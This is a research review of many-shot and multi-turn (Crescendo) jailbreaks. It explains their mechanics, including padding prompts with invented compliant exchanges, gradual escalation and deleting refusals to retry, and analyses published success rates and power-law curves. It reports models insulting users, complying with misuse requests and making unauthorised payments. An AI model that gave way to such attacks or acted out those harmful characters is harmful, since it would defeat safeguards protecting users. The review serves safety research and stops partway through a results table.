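# Many-shot and multi-turn jailbreaks: does the model gradually change its guess about which character is speaking?

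## The two kinds of attack and the idea of an inferred character

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI assistant to write something its developers trained it to refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a single prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, then adds the real request at the end. In multi-turn escalation, the attacker holds a real conversation with the assistant and gradually works up to a request it would have refused at the start. Both attacks tend to work better when more text comes before the request. One explanation is that a language model can write as many different characters and treats the preceding text as evidence about which one is speaking.

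### From next-word predictor to Assistant

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. To produce a whole reply, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The input text is called the context, and the context window is the maximum length the model can take. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had a window of 2,048 tokens. According to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly a long essay, and a little over a year later some held a million or more, the length of several long novels. A prompt with hundreds of exchanges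 needs a large context window.

A chat works the same way, with speaker labels added. The software keeps a transcript of both sides and passes all of it to the model before each reply. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people talk to it. So if an assistant behaves differently at turn thirty than at turn one, the cause is either the text added in between or randomness in how tokens are sampled.

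The weights come from two rounds of training. In the first, pretraining, developers train the model to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The result is a base model. The model can better predict the text of a novel or a web forum argument if it takes account of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A sensible next sentence depends on what each of them wants and knows. A character, in this sense, is a speaker with stable traits whose words a model can produce. Much of the literature uses the word "persona" instead.

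A base model can act as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt sets it up as one. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 prompt made up of fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. When a new question follows them, a helpful answer becomes the likely continuation. Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same method, but its example conversations show an assistant complying with harmful requests.

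Developers no longer rely on prompts alone. In the second round of training, called post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), then reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe this as teaching the model to play a particular character that is helpful, honest and harmless. Post-training makes this character, the Assistant, the model's default, and refusing harmful requests is part of the character. The training works up to a point. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, jailbreaks are becoming more difficult, but users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rewording a request or splitting it into steps.

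### Learning from the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains these lines and stops at the last arrow:

- sea otter → loutre de mer
- bread → pain
- dog → chien
- cheese →

A capable model will very probably continue with "fromage", although nobody asked for a translation. The otter example comes from the GPT-3 paper, by way of *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques. This is in-context learning. The text in the prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, so the effect disappears when the word pairs are removed. Each pair is an in-context example, or shot. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. On most tasks, more examples gave better results, and larger models gained more from them.

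In a footnote, though, they leave open whether "learning" means that the model picks up a new task from the examples or that it recognises a pattern it met in training. The word pairs probably show the model which of its existing abilities to use, since three lines are hardly enough to teach it French. Another of their tests, removing random symbols from words, looks a little more like learning a new skill.

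The same doubt applies to bad behaviour. A hundred rude replies in a prompt probably do not teach a model how to be rude, since its training data contained plenty of rudeness. They might be evidence that the speaker is a rude person. Or they might only show what a reply looks like in this document, just as the word pairs show that the right-hand column is in French. We can explain the word pairs without assuming that the model imagines a French speaker.

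### Who wrote the assistant's past replies

*Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024), the research paper behind Anthropic's post, describes prompts containing up to hundreds of demonstrations of bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that the model still refuses the final request after a handful of invented exchanges. Beyond a certain number (the tests went up to 256), harmful answers become steadily more common, following a curve called a power law. Anthropic found the same kind of curve when it gave the model increasing numbers of examples of harmless tasks, and suggests that the attack may be a special case of in-context learning. A harmless version of the attack would be a prompt with a hundred exchanges in which someone asks for directions or a recipe and gets an insult back, followed by a question about the capital of Peru.

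Crescendo, the best-known form of multi-turn escalation, appeared on 2 April 2024, the same day as Anthropic's post. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), all then at Microsoft, describe a conversation that opens with a general, apparently harmless question and escalates gradually, with each step referring back to what the model has just written. They tested it on several public systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's chat assistant, and report high success rates on all of them.

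In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes the assistant's earlier replies, whereas in multi-turn escalation the model writes them itself. This difference matters a good deal for what we can learn about characters from either attack, though people often group the two as "long-context" problems.

An attacker who invents the model's replies can make them as blatant as he likes from the first line, even if the model would almost never have produced them. A researcher can write hundreds of these replies separately, add them one at a time, and keep the final question fixed, which makes the experiment clean. A real conversation doesn't allow this control. The model had a reasonable chance of producing each reply at that point in the conversation, each reply depends on the earlier ones, and the user's requests change along the way. If the model complies at turn eight, the seven earlier replies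 may have caused this, or the eighth request may simply have been easier to grant than a blunt request for the same thing. Still, real conversations are closer to what happens with ordinary users, some of whom drift into unusual requests without meaning to.

### Many characters held open

The idea that the text selects a speaker is older than either attack. A writer who signs as janus set it out in *Simulators* (2022), an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The essay distinguishes the simulator, the trained model, from the simulacra, the characters and scenes that the model's predictions produce. It compares the model to a law of motion, which governs both a falling stone and a walking man but is neither of them. Similarly, a model trained on prediction can produce a speaker with goals, and a different speaker with opposite goals when the prompt changes, without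 having either set of goals itself.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied this to chat assistants. In their simpler picture, the assistant plays one character, described at the start of the prompt. For many purposes they prefer a looser picture, in which the model, like an improvising performer, keeps open a range of characters consistent with the text so far. The range narrows as the conversation goes on, but the model never settles on one character.

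Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chat assistant asked to do the same will also answer yes or no consistently, and name a suitable object when the guesser gives up. But if the user regenerates that last answer, the assistant sometimes names a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. Unless it had written an object down somewhere in its text, the assistant had never settled on one, and each answer had only narrowed the set of objects it could name. They think of the assistant's character in the same way, as a set of possible characters that the conversation narrows.

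On their account, the character is therefore open to revision. The prompt can only describe it briefly, and the conversation then extends or overwrites that description, so a user can coax the assistant, "deliberately or unwittingly", into a part its designers never intended. They had in mind the Bing chatbot of February 2023, which threatened some users and declared its love to others. They wrote this nearly a year before Crescendo, and it is a fair description of how multi-turn escalation might work. They also warn against reading a jailbreak as revealing the model's true voice. In their view the model has no such voice, and a jailbreak shows that it can support disagreeable characters.

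This account mainly concerns the base model, before post-training has favoured any one character. Shanahan and colleagues offer it as a vocabulary for describing behaviour, and expressly take no position on whether anything inside the model represents a character. Marks and colleagues, among others, have since made the stronger claim that post-training selects and refines one of the characters the model learned in pretraining.

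### How evidence about a speaker adds up

In twenty questions an answer rules objects out altogether. Evidence about people is softer, because a polite person can be curt on a bad day. What is needed is a rule for shifting weight from one possibility to another, and probability theory has one, Bayes' rule. For two rival hypotheses it takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

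The prior odds are how probable the first hypothesis is relative to the second before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis relative to the second. The posterior odds are how probable the first hypothesis is relative to the second after seeing the evidence, and they become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

Take a stranger on the telephone who may be a rude person or a polite one. Say that one caller in ten is rude, so that the prior odds of rude to polite are 1 to 9. Rude callers make a curt remark 40% of the time and polite ones 10% of the time. A curt remark then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of "rude". A civil remark, with 60% against 90%, has a ratio of two thirds, which is mild evidence the other way. The caller makes two curt remarks and then a civil one:

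| After | Multiply by | Odds, rude to polite | Probability of rude | Log odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 : 9 | 10% | −0.95 |
| First curt remark | 4 | 4 : 9 | 31% | −0.35 |
| Second curt remark | 4 | 16 : 9 | 64% | +0.25 |
| Civil remark | 2/3 | 32 : 27 | 54% | +0.07 |

The last column gives the logarithm of the odds. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each curt remark adds the same amount, 0.60, and the civil one subtracts 0.18. A total of zero means even odds. The crossover point is the number of remarks at which the total passes zero, which here is two.

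As evidence adds up, the probability of "rude" rises slowly at first and then seems to jump. If the prior odds are one to a million, as they might be for a speaker with a very strong reputation for good manners, five curt remarks raise the probability to 0.1%, eight to 6%, ten to more than 50%, and twelve to 94%. Someone who looked only at the speaker's manner would notice little for eight remarks and then see what looked like a change of personality, though every remark carried the same weight. The million-to-one prior only moved the crossover from two remarks to ten.

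This assumes that the remarks are independent of one another once the type of caller is known, so it would overcount the evidence from a caller who repeats one insult fifty times.

The same reasoning applies to a language model if characters replace callers. The probability of the next word is then an average of the probabilities each character would give it, weighted by how probable each character is given the text so far. *Simulators* claims that pretraining rewards exactly this kind of prediction, but a real model may fall well short of what training rewards.

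If a speaker's remarks are drawn from the weighted mixture itself, as a model's own replies would be on the role-play account, they cannot on average shift the weights of a perfect updater. With "rude" at 10%, a curt remark has a 13% chance of appearing. If it appears, "rude" rises to 31%; if a civil remark appears instead, "rude" falls to 7%. Weighted by their chances, those two outcomes average to the original 10%, and the same holds for any other numbers. In multi-turn escalation, then, a steady push in one direction would have to come from the user's words or from the model not being a perfect updater of this kind, which may well be the case after post-training. This limit does not apply to many-shot jailbreaking, because someone else wrote the replies in the prompt.

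The character-inference view is that these attacks work by shifting the model's guess about who is speaking. "Guess" is shorthand for the weights in that average, which the model need not calculate explicitly. This view has two main rivals. The pattern-learning view is that the model continues a pattern in the prompt and need not represent a speaker to do so. The weakened-refusal view is that long or gradual inputs fall outside what refusal training covered, so refusal fails while the character stays the same. The character-inference and pattern-learning views overlap, since Shanahan and colleagues base their account of role-play on the model's ability to carry on in the same vein, which is the whole explanation on the pattern-learning view. Testing the character-inference view therefore means checking whether the measurements match the updating in the table and whether anything else would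 produce the same results.

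## How success grows with the number of examples

If the text of a prompt is evidence about who is speaking, each added example should shift the model's guess a little, even the early ones that don't visibly change its behaviour. This line of research began with the measurements in Anthropic's 2024 paper on many-shot jailbreaking. Cem Anil and colleagues filled prompts with between one and 256 invented exchanges and recorded how readily the models followed the examples. They ran most of the experiments on Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, so the figures describe a generation of assistants that has since been replaced.

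### Three sets of questions

One set contained about 10,000 requests for help with misuse, in four categories: violence and hatred, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. Another contained yes/no questions that test for malign personality traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, with 2,000 per trait. The last contained 568 harmless, human-written questions on subjects such as Cantonese opera or buying a guitar. In the example exchanges, the assistant granted the misuse requests, gave the malign answer to the personality questions, and answered the harmless questions with insults.

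The insults are especially useful for choosing between explanations. Assistants aren't trained to refuse questions about Cantonese opera, so a rude answer to one is hard to describe as a failed refusal. A defender of the weakened-refusal view could reply that training also suppresses rudeness and that long prompts weaken this suppression too, but then the view would no longer be only about refusal.

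The researchers built each prompt by shuffling the examples and putting a new question at the end. When they counted harmful replies, they kept the same final questions and changed only the number of exchanges before them. They used only the personality questions to compare five models: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70B), and Mistral 7B. The results on misuse and insults come only from Anthropic's models.

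### Rates of harmful replies

The simpler of the paper's two measures is the percentage of replies that are harmful. Claude 2.0 itself judged which replies were harmful. On misuse requests, its judgments matched the researchers' labels in about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled cases. For insults, it used a low threshold, counting a reply as harmful if any part of it was rude, mean or irreverent.

Insults took the fewest examples to elicit. Anthropic found that Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its replies with about 8 examples in the prompt, and in more than 90% with 256. On the personality questions, around 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the psychopathic answer almost every time. Claude 2.0 adopted the other malign traits just as consistently.

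Misuse requests needed many more examples. These are the percentages of harmful replies from Claude 2.0:

| Examples | Violence and hatred | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
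| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The number of examples that makes Claude 2.0 rude in most of its replies has almost no effect on how it responds to misuse requests. The low bar for counting a reply as an insult may explain part of this gap. Developers may also train their models much harder against helping with weapons than against being rude.

The longest misuse prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and Anthropic saw no plateau in the rate of harmful replies. Three of the table's columns fit that description, but discrimination rose by only 3 points between 128 and 205 examples, about as much as chance alone could produce. All the percentages are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each cell is based on 256 prompts, so a zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

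A separate part of the team, using its own code, tried the attack on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 examples, 31% of the attempts on Claude 2.0 succeeded. The best earlier attack in HarmBench's published results succeeded 2% of the time on the same model. The researchers suspect that 31% is too low, because some kinds of request were rare in the collection and therefore among the examples. That figure is also near the bottom of the table's range for 128 examples. The test shows that the effect does not depend on one set of questions or one piece of software, but the same team ran it. The paper has no error bars, and Anthropic kept the code and data private, so outsiders could not rerun the original experiments exactly.

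### Change before the first harmful reply

Going by the rates alone, one would think that the first eight examples of misuse do nothing. The paper's other measure, the negative log-likelihood, shows whether this is so. The researchers take a harmful reply that already exists, place it after the final question, and read off the probability that the model gives to each token of it in turn. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole reply, and the measure is minus the natural logarithm of that:

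negative log-likelihood = −log P(reply | prompt)

A reply that is certain scores 0. A reply with an even chance scores 0.69, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance scores 6.9. Lower scores mean the harmful reply has become more likely.

Researchers can measure the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply without waiting for the model to write one. If the probability of an insult rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a researcher who collects 256 replies will almost certainly see no insults in either case, but the negative log-likelihood falls from 13.8 to 9.2. Measuring it also takes little compute, because one pass through a prompt with a hundred exchanges gives a value for each of the hundred replies, each with a different number of examples before it.

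The reply to a yes/no question is a single word, so the score converts directly into a rate. A score of 0.01 means the model gives the malign answer 99% of the time. Scores for longer replies are harder to interpret, because even a model that is certain to insult the user could do so in countless ways, so any particular insult is very improbable. Anthropic's scores for insults were around 100, although more than half of Claude 2.0's replies were insulting after 8 examples. For long replies, the change in the score as examples are added is therefore more informative than the score itself. A fall from 120 to 110, though it may look small on a chart, makes that exact reply about 22,000 times more likely.

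### The power law

When the researchers plotted the negative log-likelihood against the number of examples, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points settled onto a straight line once the prompt held enough examples. A straight line on such a plot is a power law. Anthropic fitted this formula, where n is the number of examples and E means the average over many questions and prompts:

−E[log P] = C n^(−α) + K

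C sets the starting height of the curve. With one example in the prompt, the score is C + K, so a model with a large C starts very far from misbehaving. The exponent α sets how fast the score falls as examples are added. K is a floor that the score approaches but never crosses, however long the prompt. If K were 0.69 on a yes/no test, the typical probability of the malign answer could never rise above a half. The plot is a straight line when K is zero and flattens towards the right when K is positive.

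An invented case makes this easier to follow. Suppose that the harmful reply is a single rude word, with C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0. An exponent of 0.5 means dividing C by the square root of the number of examples:

| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the rude word | Expected number in 256 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% | 2 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% | 21 |
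| 64 | 1.25 | 29% | 73 |

Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the score. The largest relative change comes from the first increase, from one example to four, which makes the rude word about 150 times more likely. The formula contains no threshold, but someone who only counted rude replies might conclude that the attack has one, because they would see almost none until somewhere between 4 and 16 examples.

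The rude caller in the previous section also seemed to change suddenly after a long run of remarks that all carried equal weight. So we would expect a late, steep rise in the rate of bad behaviour from Bayesian updating, from a power law, and probably from many other gradual processes.

C and α matter in different ways to anyone trying to stop the attack. In the invented case, doubling C to 20 raises the number of examples needed to reach a score of 1.25 from 64 to 256, a delay that a longer prompt overcomes. Halving α to 0.25 instead, with C still at 10, raises the number to 4,096. Anthropic found that ordinary safety training mainly raised C and left α much as it was, and that relabelling the speakers in the dialogue also changed C without much changing α.

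The formula describes an average of logarithms, which can hide large differences between questions. Suppose that half the questions in a yes/no test have a score of 0.1 and the other half a score of 9.9. The model gives the malign answer about 90% of the time on the first half and almost never on the second, which comes to 45% overall. But the average score is 5, and if every question had that score, the model would give the malign answer less than 1% of the time. The average curve can therefore be smooth even if the model changes abruptly on one question after another.

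### Harmless tasks follow the same form

To compare the attack with ordinary in-context learning, the researchers gave the model increasing numbers of solved examples from six standard question sets unrelated to safety, on topics such as logic, trivia and common sense. The score for the correct answer also fell along a power law. Earlier researchers had found a similar curve for ordinary text, which becomes easier to predict as the model reads more of it.

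Anthropic treats this as "some evidence" that the two effects share a mechanism, which seems about right. The researchers found that misbehaviour and trivia followed the same kind of curve. A difference would have been a reason to look for a special cause, such as a safeguard that fails at a certain prompt length. However, a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit many smooth declines, and two processes can follow the same kind of curve for different reasons. The harmless tests also used the base model underlying Claude 2.0, whereas the main attacks targeted the finished assistant.

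The result is awkward for the character-inference view because we don't need to assume a new speaker to explain why a model gets better at logic puzzles after seeing fifty of them solved. A defender can reply that solved puzzles are also evidence about the document, and that inferring who is speaking is one case of inferring what kind of text it is. But if the view is broadened in this way, it is hard to distinguish from the pattern-learning view using these curves alone.

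### Larger models

Anthropic also ran the attack on versions of Claude 2.0 in several sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger ones generally needed fewer examples to reach a given chance of misbehaving. Their curves fell faster, with a larger α, and the researchers report the same pattern for in-context learning on many tasks. Brown and colleagues similarly found that larger versions of GPT-3 gained more from the examples in a prompt. Models that are better at learning from their prompts may therefore be more vulnerable, unless developers find a way to stop them from learning to misbehave from examples.

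An appendix to the paper complicates this. The researchers fitted a single formula to the number of examples and the size of the model, using an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters (individual weights). On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the formula fitted well with the same exponent for every model size and a floor that varied with size.

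The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since a higher floor can make a score appear to fall more slowly. Suppose the scores of two imaginary models both follow 8 divided by the square root of n, the number of examples, but the smaller model has an extra floor of 2. Between 1 and 64 examples, the larger model's score drops from 8 to 1, and the smaller model's from 10 to 3. Fitting a plain power law with no floor to those endpoints would give an exponent of 0.5 for the larger model and about 0.29 for the smaller, although the part that depends on the examples is identical. The floor cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers report that their combined formula did not seem to hold for the psychopathy questions, so size may really change the speed of learning there.

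### The start of the curve

The plain power law fails when there are no examples at all. As n approaches zero, the predicted score goes to infinity, which would mean that a model without examples in its prompt could never give the harmful reply. Real models give it some small probability. Anthropic therefore tried a modified version, the bounded power law:

negative log-likelihood = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

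The new quantity, n_c, is roughly the number of examples at which the curve starts to fall noticeably. With no examples, the score is C + K. While n is much smaller than n_c, the bracket stays close to 1 and the score barely changes. Once n is much larger than n_c, the 1 is negligible and the formula reduces to the ordinary power law.

With C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0 as before, and n_c set to 5, the score starts at 10 and is still about 7.1 after five examples. It reaches 5 at 15 examples, 2.5 at 75 and 1.25 at 315, whereas the plain law reached 1.25 at 64. The attacker therefore needs many more examples when the curve starts flat, even though both curves have the same exponent.

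The bounded power law fit the psychopathy scores fairly well for models of different sizes, including at small numbers of examples, where the plain power law fits worst. A strong initial commitment to the Assistant would also be easiest to see with few examples. The researchers point out that the bounded version may fit well only because it has one more number to adjust. They regard the exact form of the curve as unsettled, which limits what we can infer from it about the underlying process.

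### Models of 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) also reports a power law between score and number of examples for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) studied the attack on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tested a defence on both downloadable models and models that companies offer only through an online interface. The defence substantially reduced the attack's success rate, so the attack must still have been succeeding fairly often against undefended models. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which each harmful example is added evidence for a harmful mode of the model,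 much like the curt remarks of the telephone caller.

Less public evidence is available for the most capable commercial models. OpenAI reports that its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks considerably better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the improvement extends to longer runs of messages and actions. This is a developer's account of its own product, and it covers jailbreaks in general, not how the chance of a harmful reply changes between 1 example and 256. A limited search found no curve showing that change for any flagship model of 2025 or 2026, although developers may well have measured one privately or published one somewhere less prominent.

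Greater robustness in a newer model is hard to interpret without a curve showing how its resistance changes as examples are added. Its resistance might start higher but fall just as fast, in which case a long enough prompt would still succeed. It might fall more slowly, which would be a deeper change in how the model responds to examples. Or the model itself might be no different, and a separate filter might be catching the prompt before it arrives. Anthropic was already classifying and modifying prompts before passing them to the model in 2024. A failed attack on a commercial service may therefore be no evidence about which character the model guesses is speaking, because the model may never have received the original prompt.

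## How success grows over a conversation

Multi-turn attacks tend to succeed more often as the number of turns grows. It is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from the text the model has already read, because each turn also brings a new request and another chance to get a harmful answer.

### How well Crescendo worked

Russinovich and colleagues first tested their gradually escalating conversations by hand on seven systems, which ran on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. They tried ten forbidden tasks on each system, with up to four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 cases, although in two of these a separate filter caught the finished text.

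They then wrote software to run the attack, using GPT-4 to write the messages and judge the results, and compared it with four other methods on 50 tasks. They report that Crescendo did 29–61% better than the other methods on GPT-4 and 49–71% better on Gemini Pro. These figures are Crescendo's lead as a share of its own success rate, not percentage points. On GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs and the other methods in 22% to 40%, a lead of 16 to 34 points. On Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6% of runs and the others in 24% to 42.4%, a lead of 40 to 59 points.

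Two of the four attacks compared with Crescendo also used several turns. Crescendo led the other two, which used a single message, by 16 and 19 points on GPT-4 and by 47 and 50 on Gemini Pro. One of these single-message attacks was many-shot jailbreaking. The researchers had to rebuild it from its description with a substitute set of examples, so it may have been weaker than Anthropic's version. Crescendo's lead shrinks if the attacker can try ten times and keep the best result. On GPT-4, Crescendo then succeeded on 49 of the 50 tasks and many-shot jailbreaking on 43. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current assistants.

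### Why earlier replies matter

Russinovich and colleagues think Crescendo exploits a model's tendency to follow patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text the model wrote. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) compares the attack to the "foot-in-the-door" technique from psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

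The researchers tested this on Llama 2 70B, whose probabilities they could read directly. In a conversation of three messages, the last message asked for a paragraph containing a swear word. They measured compliance by the probability that the model's reply would open with "Sure", and refusal by the probability that it would open with "I" (as in "I cannot"). The chance of compliance was 99.9% with both earlier exchanges in place and 17.3% without the first exchange.

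They also fed the model its own previous reply one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance rose as they added sentences, except where a sentence acknowledged that the word was controversial. When they removed the most influential sentence, the chance still climbed to 100%. The telephone caller's remarks in the first section added up in much the same way.

Another of their results fits the character-inference view less well. They kept the earlier conversation the same but changed the last message to name the swear word instead of referring back to it, and compliance fell below 1%. If the conversation had already shifted the model's guess towards a foul-mouthed speaker, it is odd that naming the word should undo nearly all of the effect. A defender of the view could say that the blunter message is itself evidence about what sort of conversation this is. A simpler explanation seems to be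 that the explicit word triggered a refusal that the indirect wording had avoided, as the weakened-refusal view would predict. Still, the test covered only one conversation with one model, and the measure of compliance depended on the first word of the reply.

### Each turn is another try

Suppose an assistant has a 10% chance of being rude at every turn, whatever came before. The chance that it has been rude at least once is 10% after one turn, 41% after five, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. A chart of these figures could be misread as showing that the assistant became more likely to be rude as the conversation went on, although its behaviour never changed. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training models for multi-turn safety, makes the more general point that small risks at each turn can add up to a large one over a long interaction.

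*SEMA-Auto* (2026) counts only the final turn when it compares attacks. If a researcher counts a success at any of N turns, the fair comparison is with a single-message attacker who gets N attempts. The two ways of counting can give very different results. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested eight models in 4,000 conversations about medical self-treatment, each with three user messages. The final reply was unsafe in 53.1% of the conversations, but at least one reply was unsafe in 71.6%.

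The hazard, a measure from survival analysis, can help separate repeated tries from a real build-up. It is the share of conversations that fail at a given turn, out of those that had not failed before. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses it to study how long models stick to correct factual answers under pressure. For the rude assistant above, the hazard is 10% at every turn. If earlier text made rudeness more likely, the hazard would rise.

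A falling hazard is harder to interpret because the conversations most vulnerable to a jailbreak tend to drop out first. If half of all conversations have a 50% risk at each turn and the other half have none, the hazard is 25% at the first turn, 17% at the second and 10% at the third, even though the risk in each conversation stays the same.

By a rough calculation from the counts in *TAF-MED*, about 26% of conversations turned unsafe at the first reply, 54% of those still safe did so at the second, and 17% of the remainder did so at the third. Repeated tries alone would not explain why the rate doubled at the second reply, but the user's second message also differed from the first and may simply have been more effective. The drop at the third reply could mean that the conversations still safe by then were mostly the ones that were hard to jailbreak.

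An attacker who reads each reply can also adapt the next message to it. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) swapped parts between several multi-turn methods to find out which parts mattered. How a method wrote its messages accounted for most of the variation in success, and the two strongest methods both wrote each message in response to the conversation so far. A better-adapted message can raise the success rate at turn six even if the model is no more compliant than at turn one.

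Stopping rules can also distort the relationship between conversation length and success. *PsychoPass* (2026) analysed 7,525 automated Crescendo conversations, of which 69.6% succeeded. The software stopped as soon as an attack succeeded, or after eight turns if none had. Successful conversations therefore lasted only 3.3 turns on average, while every failure lasted exactly eight. Plotting success against the length of these conversations would make longer ones look safer. The same problem affects comparisons of a model's internal activity in successful and failed attacks, since anything that changes with length will appear to predict the outcome.

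### Erased refusals

When a model refuses, the Crescendo software deletes the request and the refusal from the conversation, then tries another wording, up to ten times. By the end, the model's context contains a conversation in which the assistant agreed every time.

On the character-inference view, a perfect updater's own replies cannot, on average, shift its guess about who is speaking, because the steps towards "rude" and away from it balance. But if the user deletes every civil reply and asks again until a curt one comes, only the steps towards "rude" are left. With the telephone caller's numbers, two curt replies in the history raise the probability of "rude" from 10% to 64%, and the user needs about 13 tries on average to collect them. Deleting refusals therefore makes Crescendo more like many-shot jailbreaking, because the attacker chooses which of the assistant's past replies to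 keep, even though the model still writes them.

If this is right, refusals that stay in the conversation should make later refusals more likely, and there are some signs of this. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) kept the full history in conversations of up to ten rounds. When the attack failed, compliance scores varied in the early rounds and then settled near outright refusal by rounds six to ten. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a test of medical safety, found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of replies that mentioned the user's manipulation rose from 0.9% in the first turn to 38.8% in the fourth, when only 4.1% of replies were unsafe. Against the same attacker, GPT-4.1-mini started with a similar rate of unsafe replies but reached 78.8%.

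So the same kind of pressure can push two models in opposite directions. On the character-inference view, each refusal strengthened the model's guess that the Assistant was speaking. The pattern-learning view also predicts further refusals, because a run of refusals is a pattern to continue. A model might also recognise pressure more easily as it accumulates. Running the same conversations with the refusals kept and then with them deleted would at least show how much the deletion contributes.

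### Comparisons with a fixed number of attempts

Zhang and colleagues compared five multi-turn methods on 159 requests from HarmBench. They first gave each method the settings from its original paper, with up to 50 messages to the target model. Then they limited all five to ten messages and no fresh starts. Success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points for three methods, depending on the target, because much of their apparent strength came from extra searching. Crescendo's success rate changed by no more than 5 points.

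The choice of judge mattered even more for some methods. When Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if three automated judges agreed, one method's success rate on GPT-4o dropped from 86.8% to 17.6%, but Crescendo's dropped only from 74.2% to 64.8%. The study shows that Crescendo does not depend on a large budget or a lenient judge, but the study did not include a single-message attack for comparison.

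Studies that do make this comparison disagree about how much advantage conversations still have. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt per request and found that conversations still succeeded more often than single messages, and that success rose with the number of turns. But conversations of different lengths appear to have been tested on different requests, so the advantage over single messages is better supported than the rise with more turns. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an experiment on AI agents, attackers limited to a single message peaked at 73.1% success and those allowed three turns at 77.4%, although the single-message attackers could write more text. *M2S* (2025) reports that successful conversations condensed into one message often worked at least as well as the originals.

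*M2S* also cites an earlier result in which people holding multi-turn conversations succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests against strong defences, while automated single-message attacks succeeded on less than 10%. Some of that gap may come from the difference between skilled people and software rather than from the number of turns.

A single average for the advantage of multi-turn attacks can also mislead, because the advantage may come mostly from one technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorised payments. With one technique, they succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. The difference was tiny for every other technique. The test was narrow and measured payments, not refusals.

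Some of the advantage probably remains when the number of attempts is equal. Its size seems to vary so much with the task, the technique and the model that a general estimate would mean little.

### Success from turn to turn

*MUSE* (2025) varied the maximum number of turns for attacks on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate rose at first and levelled off at three to five turns. *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that accept images, found more harmful replies in longer dialogues overall, but results for individual requests varied unpredictably. The same request might succeed at two turns, fail at four and six, and succeed again at eight.

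The longest conversations come from Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three downloadable models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate safety classifier labelled every reply. These are the percentages of replies it labelled safe:

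| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
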